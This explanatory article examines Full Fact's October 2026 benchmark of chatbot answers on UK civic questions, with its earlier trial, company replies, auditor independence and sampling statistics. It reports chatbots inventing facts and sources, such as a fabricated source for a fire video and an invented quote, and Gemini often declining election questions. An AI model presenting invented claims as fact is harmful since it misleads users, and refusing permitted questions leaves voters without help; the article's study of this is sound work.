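# Full Fact's October 2026 report on inconsistent and overconfident AI chatbots

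## What Full Fact published, and the ideas needed to read it

In mid-October 2026, Full Fact, a UK charity that checks public claims, published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on the reliability of AI chatbots. A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that lets people converse with a large language model, which is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text one piece at a time. Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of the questions were simple factual queries, and others touched on contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

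Full Fact described the overall results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none of them repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they repeatedly presented outdated information as current, gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations, and were uneven in attributing claims to sources. In a handful of cases they clearly failed on consistency, and one model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

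The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news item of 15 October that credits the Independent. TRT Haber calls the results "not good" in its headline. Both that headline and Full Fact's subtitle, "Why AI chatbots have a confidence problem", are blunter than Full Fact's own summary.

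Full Fact plans this report as the first in a series of assessments over the following year, and appears not to have published a second by early December 2026.

### Why a fact-checking charity turned to chatbots

A cross-party group of trustees launched Full Fact in 2010 to raise standards in UK public debate, according to Full Fact's *Who we are*. It became a charity in 2014, after the Charity Commission rejected its first application, and now has more than 40 staff. They check claims by politicians, public institutions and the media, along with viral content online, and press the people responsible to correct their mistakes. Individuals, charitable trusts and other funders pay for the work, according to Full Fact's *Funding* page. Full Fact has developed automated fact-checking software for more than a decade. Its current AI tools monitor millions of sentences a day, pick out claims and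 match them with fact checks that people have already written.

Full Fact's project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, argues for testing chatbots because so many people use them. Google says that 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, the machine-written text at the top of most Google search results. That count includes people who never chose to consult an AI, because AI Overviews appear by default, and the product is not among the five chatbots that TRT Haber lists. The charity's June annual report has figures for tools closer to those being tested. It says that 54% of UK adults use AI tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, as do 79% of those aged 16 to 24 (Full Fact, 2026).

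In polling for the same annual report, only 5% of UK adults said they would be most likely to turn to an AI tool if they doubted something they had read during an election campaign. But 49% said they would search online, and Google search results now often begin with an AI Overview. The 2.5 billion figure is therefore relevant to the argument, though less directly than the project page suggests.

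Full Fact is partly worried about the form of these answers. A page of search results names several sources, which the reader can compare. An AI system condenses the same material into a single reply, often leaving out disagreement, uncertainty or the limits of the evidence. The links usually remain available under an AI Overview, but a chatbot may not list any, and services differ in how they cite sources.

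The charity had also found errors itself. In August 2025 it took screenshots from misleading videos it had already fact-checked and ran them through Google Lens, which searches by image. For at least ten clips, the AI Overview either failed to recognise inauthentic content or repeated false claims about what the pictures showed. Some identical searches produced contradictory results. A trial of chatbots that began in February 2026 then found 39 major errors in five months. At the end of the trial, Full Fact argued that no independent, public-interest mechanism existed to evaluate these services systematically, and gave this as its reason for building one.

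### How a chatbot produces an answer

Most of the failures in the October report are easier to understand with a rough picture of the machinery.

A developer trains a large language model by having it predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, over an enormous body of writing. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers. Further training teaches the model to answer questions. Whatever the finished model has learned about pensions or voter ID is spread through those numbers, together with everything else it has learned, rather than stored in documents it can look up.

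A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. If a rule changes after that date, a model without access to newer information can draw only on the old rule.

To write an answer, the model computes from the question a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It usually picks partly at random, so likelier pieces come up more often, but not every time.

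Suppose the council in an invented town, Eastmere, charges £50 a year to collect garden waste. Until April 2026 the charge was £45. A model that has written "The charge is £" might give "50" a probability of 90%, "45" a probability of 8%, and other numbers the remaining 2%. About eight in a hundred people who ask would then read that the charge is £45. The rest of the sentence may look the same whichever number appears. If most of the training text dates from before April 2026, "45" may well be the usual answer and "50" the rare one.

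Many chatbots can get around the cutoff by web retrieval, which means searching the web while answering. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. This helps a great deal with recent facts, but it also adds new sources of error, since the system has to decide whether to search, choose among the results and read them correctly. In one case from the 2025 investigation, a video on social media was presented as showing the car crash that killed the footballer Diogo Jota and his brother, but the footage was of a 2023 accident in the United States. Google's AI Overview described a black car wrapped round a tree, which was not what the image showed. Google had apparently matched the image to a Full Fact article about a different piece of content on the same subject, so an answer can be wrong even when its source is reliable.

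People normally use a chatbot through an app or a website, but software can send questions directly to the underlying model through an API (application programming interface). An API suits a researcher who wants to ask the same question every day, because a short program can send it automatically. The app may add instructions that the user never sees, switch on web retrieval or choose between versions of the model, while someone using the API may have to make those choices themselves. The app and the API can therefore give different answers to the same question, even under the same brand name.

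### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Hallucinations are a fairly natural result of the process above, because training rewards likely text. Likely text is often true, but when a model has little relevant information, it can still produce text that only resembles a true statement.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written himself. Claude wrote that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth remarks that such a number "makes a sentence feel checked", and says he caught the error only because the work was his own.

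Not every false answer is a hallucination in this sense. When the consumer organisation Which? put money questions to several AI tools, ChatGPT invented a savings product. It also directed people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service. That advice was once correct, but the service has since closed. Both answers are equally unhelpful to someone who acts on them, but more recent information would fix the pensions answer and might do nothing to reduce a tendency to invent things.

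### Benchmarks and annotation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and scoring rules for comparing models. Since every model is given the same questions, differences in the scores should reflect differences between the models, if the questions are good and the marking is fair.

Benchmarks vary widely in size. The Open Data Institute (ODI) built CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of more than 22,000 machine-generated question-and-answer pairs, from public information on the government's website, gov.uk. It used the benchmark to compare 11 models on the factuality and length of their answers and on how often they declined to answer. Full Fact used only 22 questions, but people annotated the responses and could consider qualities that are hard to judge by matching one text against another, such as whether an answer on asylum support was balanced.

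In annotation, a person marks a response against set criteria and usually has something to compare it with. Full Fact wrote benchmark (reference) answers for its questions and published them in an appendix. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study across 15 countries, also used reference descriptions. One group of experts wrote them and a different group used them for orientation while scoring the chatbots, so that experts would not grade answers against their own prose.

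### The five criteria

Full Fact's annotators marked answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Here is what each requires, with an invented answer about Eastmere's garden waste that fails only that criterion.

- Factuality: the claims in the answer are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. *A failing answer:* the chatbot links to the council's current page but gives the charge as £65, a figure that the page does not contain.
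- Transparency: the answer makes clear where its claims come from, how certain they are and which parts are opinion. *A failing answer:* "It costs £50 a year", which is right and up to date, with no source and no suggestion of where to check.
- Timeliness: the answer reflects current information, or warns that it may be out of date. *A failing answer:* to someone who asks what the service costs, the chatbot replies that the charge in 2025 was £45 and links to that year's notice. This is true, and no help to anyone paying now.
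- Consistency: the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings. *A failing pair of answers:* on Sunday the chatbot gives the charge as £50, with a link. On Monday it offers no figure and sends the user to the council's website.
- Civic responsibility: on questions that matter to democracy, the answer is balanced, does not amplify misinformation and helps people to take part. *A failing answer:* before a local vote on scrapping the charge, the chatbot sets out the case for scrapping it, accurately and with good sources, and leaves out the case against.

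These criteria overlap. If a chatbot simply states "the charge is £45", and that figure is old and false, the one mistake counts against it on both timeliness and factuality. If it answers £45 on Sunday and £50 on Monday, it also loses marks for consistency. Low marks on three criteria need not mean three separate faults. Unlike the other criteria, consistency can't be judged from a single answer, so Full Fact had to ask the same questions day after day.

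Full Fact's criteria do not include confidence, the word in the report's subtitle. The closest is transparency, which partly concerns whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. Timeliness also covers whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Full Fact's summary of its findings does not list overconfidence as a separate result, so the charge presumably rests on a pattern across the criteria, in which chatbots present last year's figure as today's, or one nation's rule as the whole UK's, without a caveat.

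## Full Fact's earlier trial, and what independent testing requires

People were already using chatbots to check facts before Full Fact began testing them. On X, which has the chatbot Grok built in, users commonly reply to a doubtful post by asking Grok whether it is true. In November 2025, Full Fact found that Grok and Google Lens had both mistaken fake images for pictures of an attack on a train at Huntingdon. Three months later, the charity began checking for such errors routinely.

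### How the trial worked

From February 2026, Full Fact asked several large language models about claims just before it published its fact checks of them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask, and Full Fact assessed the accuracy of the answers. Full Fact asked again once the fact check was online, hoping that any model that had been wrong would find the article and use it.

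The trial covered three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all accessed through the API. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, which it listed in an article at the end of August.

Some errors disappeared after Full Fact published its fact checks. After an accident on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated an AI-generated picture of the plane's window as real, but they answered correctly once Full Fact's article was out. Other errors persisted. Four of the five models mistook a video of a Unite the Kingdom march in September 2025 for the march of May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake after Full Fact had corrected it. In one case, a new error replaced the old one. Grok correctly answered that Keir Starmer had not banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, but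 it attributed to Mamdani a remark he had never made. After the fact check, Grok's answer left out the invented remark but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

The figure of 39 is a count of list entries, 33 from before publication and six from after. Many entries name more than one model, so counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after.

| Model | Wrong before publication | Of those, about pictures or video | Wrong after publication |
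|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 20 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Readers can't calculate an error rate from these numbers because the article doesn't say how many questions reporters asked. It also doesn't define a "major" error or confirm that every model received every question. If reporters tested 50 claims, at least one model made a major error on about two-thirds of them, but if they tested 250, the share falls to about one in eight. Either total seems possible for an organisation that published more than 640 fact checks in 2025.

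Even a proper rate would apply only to questions like these. Reporters asked about claims that were circulating online and that Full Fact thought worth checking, before it had published its own correction. The test was hard but realistic, since people are likely to ask about a viral video while it is still spreading.

Some of the drop from 60 wrong answers to seven may also be due to luck, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and Full Fact may not have repeated every question to every model. The best evidence that the fact checks helped comes from answers that cited them, such as Grok's when it corrected itself about a fake picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire.

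### What the companies replied

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously. It objected that testing through the API did not reproduce how consumers typically experience ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files.

The API objection is valid but limited. The app and the API can give different answers, so the trial can't show what a user of the ChatGPT app would have read. Full Fact partly concedes this by saying it cannot tell which versions people are using in apps or online. But OpenAI's reply, as Full Fact reports it, includes no results from the app for the same questions. At least one model in the trial had access to web content, because some of the later answers drew on Full Fact's articles. The Huntingdon errors also came from services that the public uses. Putting the same questions to the app and the API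 on the same day would show how much the choice between them affects the answers.

The point about links seems more damaging, because a model that receives only a link may be unable to open the post, or may read the caption without seeing the image. All nine of ChatGPT's errors before publication concerned pictures or video, and some answers look as if the model never saw the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated image of a rally against Reform UK in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT identified it as "the East Lancs car boot sale". If the models never saw the picture, the trial is poor evidence of how well they recognise fakes.

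However, a model that cannot see a video should state that. ChatGPT instead matched a clip of a fire in Glasgow to footage that an Israeli news outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. If ChatGPT had no access to the clip, this was a hallucination rather than a failure of image recognition, but it misleads the reader just as much. Using links in the test was probably more realistic for some products than for others. People on X ask Grok about a post directly, whereas a ChatGPT user may be more likely to upload a screenshot.

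Google objected that the study had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that does not represent how most people use AI. It added that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked".

"Out-of-date" fairly describes the two 2.5 models, which gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers before publication. But the other seven came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's latest generation at the time. If all three models faced the same questions, the newer one did somewhat better but was still far from reliable on this material. Outside testers are likely to keep facing the objection that the models they tested are out of date. Krywko describes the same difficulty in safety auditing in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, where systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

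Google's retest can't show what users were told earlier, because Google ran it after Full Fact had made contact. By then Full Fact had published its fact checks, and its second round of questions had shown that models' answers often improve after publication. So the Gemini website could be expected to do well in the retest even if it had been wrong in the spring. Google may well be right that the website would have done better all along, but showing this would require answers recorded before the fact checks appeared.

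X did not respond, although Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication.

### The case for outside auditors

Google's retest illustrates a problem that Full Fact raises at the start of its October report. A company that tests its own product chooses when to test, what to ask and which results to release. Even if it does all this honestly, outsiders have to rely on its word.

Full Fact argues that AI companies should not assess themselves, and cites remarks to the BBC by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In Full Fact's paraphrase, Suleyman said there was now broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. The auditors could not be embedded in the companies, but would have access to their systems, check that those systems are safe, and report to regulators, academics and other outside experts. Suleyman also told Fortune that coordination between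 AI labs would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

The claim of "broad agreement" had some basis by the autumn of 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies.

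The terms were much less settled. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response to that offer, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of self-regulation, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said no new regulations were needed, as Martin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*. A company can accept auditors while opposing any law that would require it to do so. It is also unclear whether Suleyman's objection to "embedded" auditors covers outsiders who work on a company's premises, or only people on its payroll.

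Full Fact agrees with Suleyman and presents its benchmark as an answer to the lack of independent scrutiny. I think this treats two different jobs as one.

Full Fact questions publicly available chatbots, so it can check whether their answers meet their makers' assurances about accuracy. It can't do the inspection that Suleyman described, because a safety auditor has to examine internal systems and sometimes unreleased models.

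### What makes a test independent

Independence has at least five parts, and a tester can have some of them without the others.

- Funding: whoever pays for the test has no stake in the result, or no means of influencing it.
- Choice of questions: the tester decides what to ask and how to mark the answers.
- Access: the tester can examine the product in the form people use and, where the question requires it, the systems and records behind it.
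- Freedom to publish: the tester needs nobody's permission to release an unfavourable result.
- Right of reply: the company can respond to the findings, and point out mistakes, but cannot suppress them.

Full Fact does well on most of these requirements. Its own staff wrote the trial's questions and judged the answers. The August article reported OpenAI's and Google's replies, including the parts that cast doubt on the trial. Full Fact has promised to publish the benchmark's results in full.

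Full Fact can ask a chatbot about voter ID without inside access, but only the companies know which versions of their models are answering the public. OpenAI and Google based their main objection on this gap. In its June annual report, Full Fact called for a legal framework to give independent researchers, including accredited fact checkers, access to platform data.

Tobitt (2026) reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* that more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income in 2024 came from Google, either directly or through funds that Google supports. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or failed to renew all of this support. The charity suggested that Google and other large US technology companies were trying to please the Trump administration. At the end of that year, it cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce.

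Technology companies still provided a good deal of Full Fact's money in 2025. Entries naming Google, Meta or Facebook in its list of funders total about £767,000, a quarter of that year's income. The true share is probably higher, because the entries naming Google for 2024 total only about £849,000, while Full Fact says it received £1 million or more from Google that year. Meta gave £343,000 in 2025 for fact-checking content on its platforms, and was still funding that work in June 2026.

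A dedicated £400,000 grant from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation in the United States covers the benchmark's first year. Full Fact says funders have no input into its editorial content or decisions, and lists a cross-party board, a conflict of interests policy and external reviews among its safeguards.

A sceptic could still argue that Full Fact might be hard on Google because it lost Google's funding, or lenient because it wants that funding back. Its head of public affairs, Mark Frankel, told Tobitt that he hoped Google would return as a funder. Three of the trial's five models were Google's, which gave Gemini more chances to fail, but Full Fact named the exact model behind each Gemini error, so readers can take the imbalance into account. Meta's chatbot was not among the five in the October report. Nothing Full Fact has published suggests that Meta's funding was the reason, and including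 the chatbot in a later round would remove the doubt.

As a fact-checking organisation, Full Fact also has its own interest, apart from any interests of its donors, in its August article's conclusion that chatbots cannot replace fact checkers. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it is a good reason to let other people check the work. The October report makes that easier by including its questions, benchmark answers and full analysis in an appendix, while the August article lists the errors without the full set of questions and answers.

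### More access, less freedom to publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked under very different terms when it reviewed Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in the autumn of 2026. It studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with chatbots' answers on civic questions. But the review shows what an outside tester can gain from access to a company, and what it may have to give up.

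METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

This access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which nobody could have done by questioning Claude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low,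 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In return, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have METR's verdict and a description of what is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

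Disputes over such terms extend beyond METR. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because both companies were concerned about trade secrets.

In early December the White House announced that AI labs would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Since the companies will do the hiring, the auditors' independence will depend largely on whether the companies can also dismiss them over unwelcome findings or stop those findings from being published.

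## How the benchmark was run, and what 22 questions can show

In Full Fact's trial, reporters asked chatbots about whichever false claim in the news they were checking. For the benchmark, the charity asked the same questions every day. This makes it much easier to notice when a chatbot changes its answer, but gives less evidence of how the chatbot would do on other questions.

### From question to mark

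Full Fact published the report in mid-October, so its ten weeks of daily questions must have started by early August. Its staff marked the responses to the 22 questions by hand, so they needed benchmark answers for comparison.

Writing a benchmark answer takes more care than writing a quiz answer. If Eastmere council raised its garden waste charge halfway through the ten weeks, £50 would be right in August and wrong in September, so the benchmark answer would need a date and a second version. A contested question may have no single figure to check, so its benchmark answer has to set out which facts and caveats a good response should include, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

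The marking standard is demanding. Full Fact promised on its project page to apply the same editorial standards it uses for claims by public figures and the media. A chatbot that gives England's rule as the rule for the whole UK falls short of that standard, even if the person asking lives in England and the rule is correct for them.

TRT Haber lists five chatbots, and a trade article, Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, gives the same number. The Disrupts article adds little independent confirmation, because the site discloses that an AI assistant drafted it from the announcement before an editor checked it.

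A chatbot's brand name doesn't fully identify what Full Fact tested. To judge whether the findings apply to the app on their own phone, a reader would need to check the methodology for the version of each model, whether Full Fact used the API or the consumer product, and whether web search was on.

Web retrieval may matter most. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models judged claims that fact checkers had already rated. The researchers scored the models on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible verdict equal weight, so a model can't do well by getting only the most common verdict right. Models using only what they had learned in training scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, though unevenly. An outdated answer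 is also harder to excuse if the chatbot could have looked up the current rule.

### A mixed result

Disrupts' headline was that chatbots "fail civic fact tests", and TRT Haber's summary was that answers tended to be incomplete, short of context or weakly sourced. Both leave out Full Fact's positive findings that many answers were accurate and that the chatbots gave no core misinformation on the more sensitive questions.

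This contrasts with the trial, in which the models gave 60 wrong answers before Full Fact published its fact checks. The results are compatible because the questions were so different. Most of the trial's errors concerned pictures and videos that had only just begun to spread. People have argued about voter ID and asylum support for years, and models' training text and the web both contain plenty of reliable material on them.

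None of the five companies appears to have replied publicly to the October report by early December 2026. OpenAI and Google complained about API testing in the earlier trial, but those complaints would apply to this report only if Full Fact used the API again.

### Why 7,700 answers are still 22 questions

Five chatbots answering 22 questions on each of 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but for most purposes the sample size is much closer to 22.

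Take an invented example. A chatbot gets 5 of the 22 questions wrong and gives the same answers every day, so its failure rate is 5/22, or about 23%. How often would it fail on other questions of the same kind? The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of underlying rates that fit an observed proportion. For a proportion p from n independent trials, its 95% limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

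The chatbot failed on 5 of the 22 questions. With so few questions, its failure rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%.

Counting every day's answer separately gives 350 failures in 1,540 answers, and the same formula then produces a much narrower interval of 21% to 25%. The extra precision is false, because the chatbot only repeated its answers to the same 22 questions, which adds no information about how it would handle a new one.

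Real chatbots do vary from day to day, so the truth lies somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe where with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is the correlation between a chatbot's results, right or wrong, on the same question on two different days. If ρ is 1, the result on a question never changes. If ρ is 0, the chatbot is no likelier to fail on a question it failed yesterday than on any other. When a chatbot answers k questions m times each, the answers carry about as much information on its overall failure rate as this number of independent answers:

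mk / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the invented chatbot, with k = 22, m = 70 and a failure rate of 23%.

| ρ | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,540 | 21% to 25% |
| 0.1 | 195 | 17% to 29% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 13% to 37% |
| 0.8 | 27 | 11% to 41% |
| 1 | 22 | 10% to 43% |

Running the test for more days would barely help. As the number of days grows, the equivalent number of independent answers approaches k/ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, even years of asking the same 22 questions every day would never give Full Fact the equivalent of more than 44. Adding chatbots doesn't solve the problem either, because developers train them on overlapping text and they can search the same web, so they will probably do badly on many of the same questions.

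Full Fact would need roughly 270 questions to estimate a failure rate of about 23% to within five percentage points either way. With the ODI's 22,000 question-and-answer pairs, the margin would shrink to about half a point, but the estimate would apply only to the kind of question that a machine can generate from gov.uk.

The small number of questions makes it especially hard to rank the chatbots. Full Fact's project page said it would give the public an independent assessment of "which AI tools they can trust". If one chatbot failed on five questions and another failed on only two of those five, the first would have done worse on all three questions where they differed. But if the two were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, and all three would favour the same chatbot a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). To reach the conventional 5% threshold for statistical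 significance, one chatbot would have to fail on at least six questions that the other got right, with no differences in the opposite direction. With 22 questions, that is likely only if there is a large gap in quality.

The small number of questions is less of a problem for most of the findings in Full Fact's summary, because they concern what chatbots sometimes do. A few clear cases are enough to show that leading chatbots sometimes give one nation's rule as if it applied throughout the UK. The sample size matters only for estimating how often they do this.

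The finding that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation is different, because it rests on seeing no failures. Suppose six of the 22 questions were of this sensitive kind (again, an invented number). A chatbot that would fail on 39% of all such questions still has about a 5% chance of answering all six without a failure. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, although five chatbots without a failure are better evidence than one.

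### What the daily repetition adds

Repeating a question helps show how stable the answer is. In the earlier Eastmere example, someone who asks once has an 8% chance of seeing the old charge. Asking once a day for 70 days raises the chance of seeing it at least once to 99.7%. In general, if an answer is wrong with probability r on any given day, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 70 days is 1 − (1 − r)⁷⁰, which is about half even when r is 1%. If the error never appears in 70 days, its true rate is probably below about 4%.

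These calculations assume that the error rate stays the same and that each day's answer is independent of the last, and neither is guaranteed over ten weeks. If a company replaced the model behind its chatbot in week four, wrong answers might suddenly start or stop. A daily record would show roughly when that happened, which a single round of testing can't do. But the results from before and after the change would come from two different models, and a ten-week average might describe neither.

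Stability is worth measuring in its own right, because a chatbot can do well on average over 70 days and still give a poor answer to someone who asks about a benefit once, on a bad day. Elena Simperl, the ODI's director of research, said of the ODI's own benchmark that developers need to address "the high levels of inconsistency seen in current systems".

The natural unit for measuring consistency is a run, meaning all of one chatbot's answers to one question. Five chatbots and 22 questions give 110 runs. Full Fact reported clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases". If a case means one run, most of the 110 had no clear failure, which is a better record than readers might expect from the report's title.

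### The choice of questions

The Wilson interval also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the ones people might ask. This assumption is hard to satisfy because nobody has a complete list of civic questions to draw from, so somebody has to choose them. Fact checkers are good at spotting where people go wrong, and may well favour questions where the rules have recently changed or differ between the four nations. This is sensible if the aim is to find faults, but it makes the results a poor guide to everyday use.

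The effect can be large. A chatbot that fails on 5% of plain questions and 40% of questions with a trap of this kind would fail on about five questions in a test with 11 of each. In a test with 19 plain questions and three with traps, the same chatbot would fail on about two. Its failure rate would drop from 23% to 10% only because the mix of questions changed.

One remedy is to report different kinds of question separately. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers to questions about US elections, reports findings on generic questions an ordinary voter might ask separately from those on adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke a bad answer. It also has sections explaining how the researchers wrote the prompts, established the correct answers and coded the responses. Full Fact's questions range from simple facts to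 contested topics, so a similar split would make sense, although each group would contain fewer than 22 questions.

Small sets of questions are common in this field. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in May on 10 false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, chose claims that were provably false and spreading online. The results therefore show how chatbots handle such claims, but have little bearing on how they answer questions about, say, pension rules.

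Some chatbots also decline to answer questions on certain subjects. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a University of Oxford study of the 2024 UK general election, found that Gemini often declined election questions, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them and was correct 78% of the time. A chatbot that declines most election questions will make few factual errors but won't help many voters, so whether it scores better than one that answers depends on how the tester counts refusals.

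Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers, so a company could correct its chatbot's answers to those 22 questions without improving it on anything else. Even if no company does this, a chatbot with web retrieval might find the benchmark answers in Full Fact's appendix. In the earlier trial, models corrected themselves by citing the charity's fact checks. If scores rise in the second report, the increase will be hard to interpret unless Full Fact has added new questions or kept some back.

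### Whether two annotators would agree

Two competent annotators can easily give the same answer different marks. They will seldom disagree about whether a charge is £45 or £50, but they may disagree about whether a reply on asylum support is balanced. Repeating the test doesn't remove this kind of error, because an annotator who judges balance more strictly than a colleague will probably do so on all 70 days.

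The usual check is to have two people mark the same answers independently and report how often they agree. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which presents a benchmark on news questions, reports how often AI judges agreed with experts. The company used these judges instead of human annotators and adjusted them until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

Two annotators who pass most answers will often agree by chance, which inflates a raw agreement rate such as 86%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 86% of answers and each passes half of all answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72, which most researchers would consider good. If each passes 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.22. Since Full Fact found many of the answers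 accurate, a raw agreement rate could make its marking of factuality look more reliable than it is.

How a tester combines the marks can matter even more than who gives them. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The 90% includes every answer with at least one of these faults, even if it was factually correct but its sources were poorly chosen.

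With five criteria, the effect could be even stronger. If a fifth of answers fail each criterion, the combined failure rate is 20% when the same answers fail all five, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) when failures are independent, and 100% when no answer fails more than one. Full Fact's summary avoids this problem by describing each weakness separately, without a combined failure rate.

A larger group of markers can at least show whether a finding depends on one newsroom's judgement. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants in 14 languages. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) reports that each organisation asked a set of 30 questions about the news, and that the assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Because the EBU study varied the country, language and marker,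 it is better evidence that problems are widespread. Full Fact varied the date instead, which gives better evidence about whether the same question gets the same answer from one day to the next.

### Compared with what?

Even if Full Fact had used 270 well-chosen questions, its annotators had agreed perfectly, and the failure rate had still been 23%, whether people should stop asking chatbots about their rights would depend on where they would go instead. A chatbot with that failure rate would be a poor substitute for a council helpline whose staff got 10% of the same questions wrong, but an improvement, at least in accuracy, on one whose staff got 30% wrong.

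Tests of chatbots often lack a comparison with people. *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, The Decoder's article on an earlier BBC study, suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. Full Fact could make this comparison fairly cheaply by giving its 22 questions to volunteers with half an hour and an ordinary search engine, then having annotators mark the answers without knowing which came from people.

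Chatbots have sometimes done better than search engines when researchers compared them. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked both about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse. Full Fact's good result on sensitive questions is consistent with this, but neither test covers searches for facts such as the current rate of a benefit, where the first result may well be the official page.

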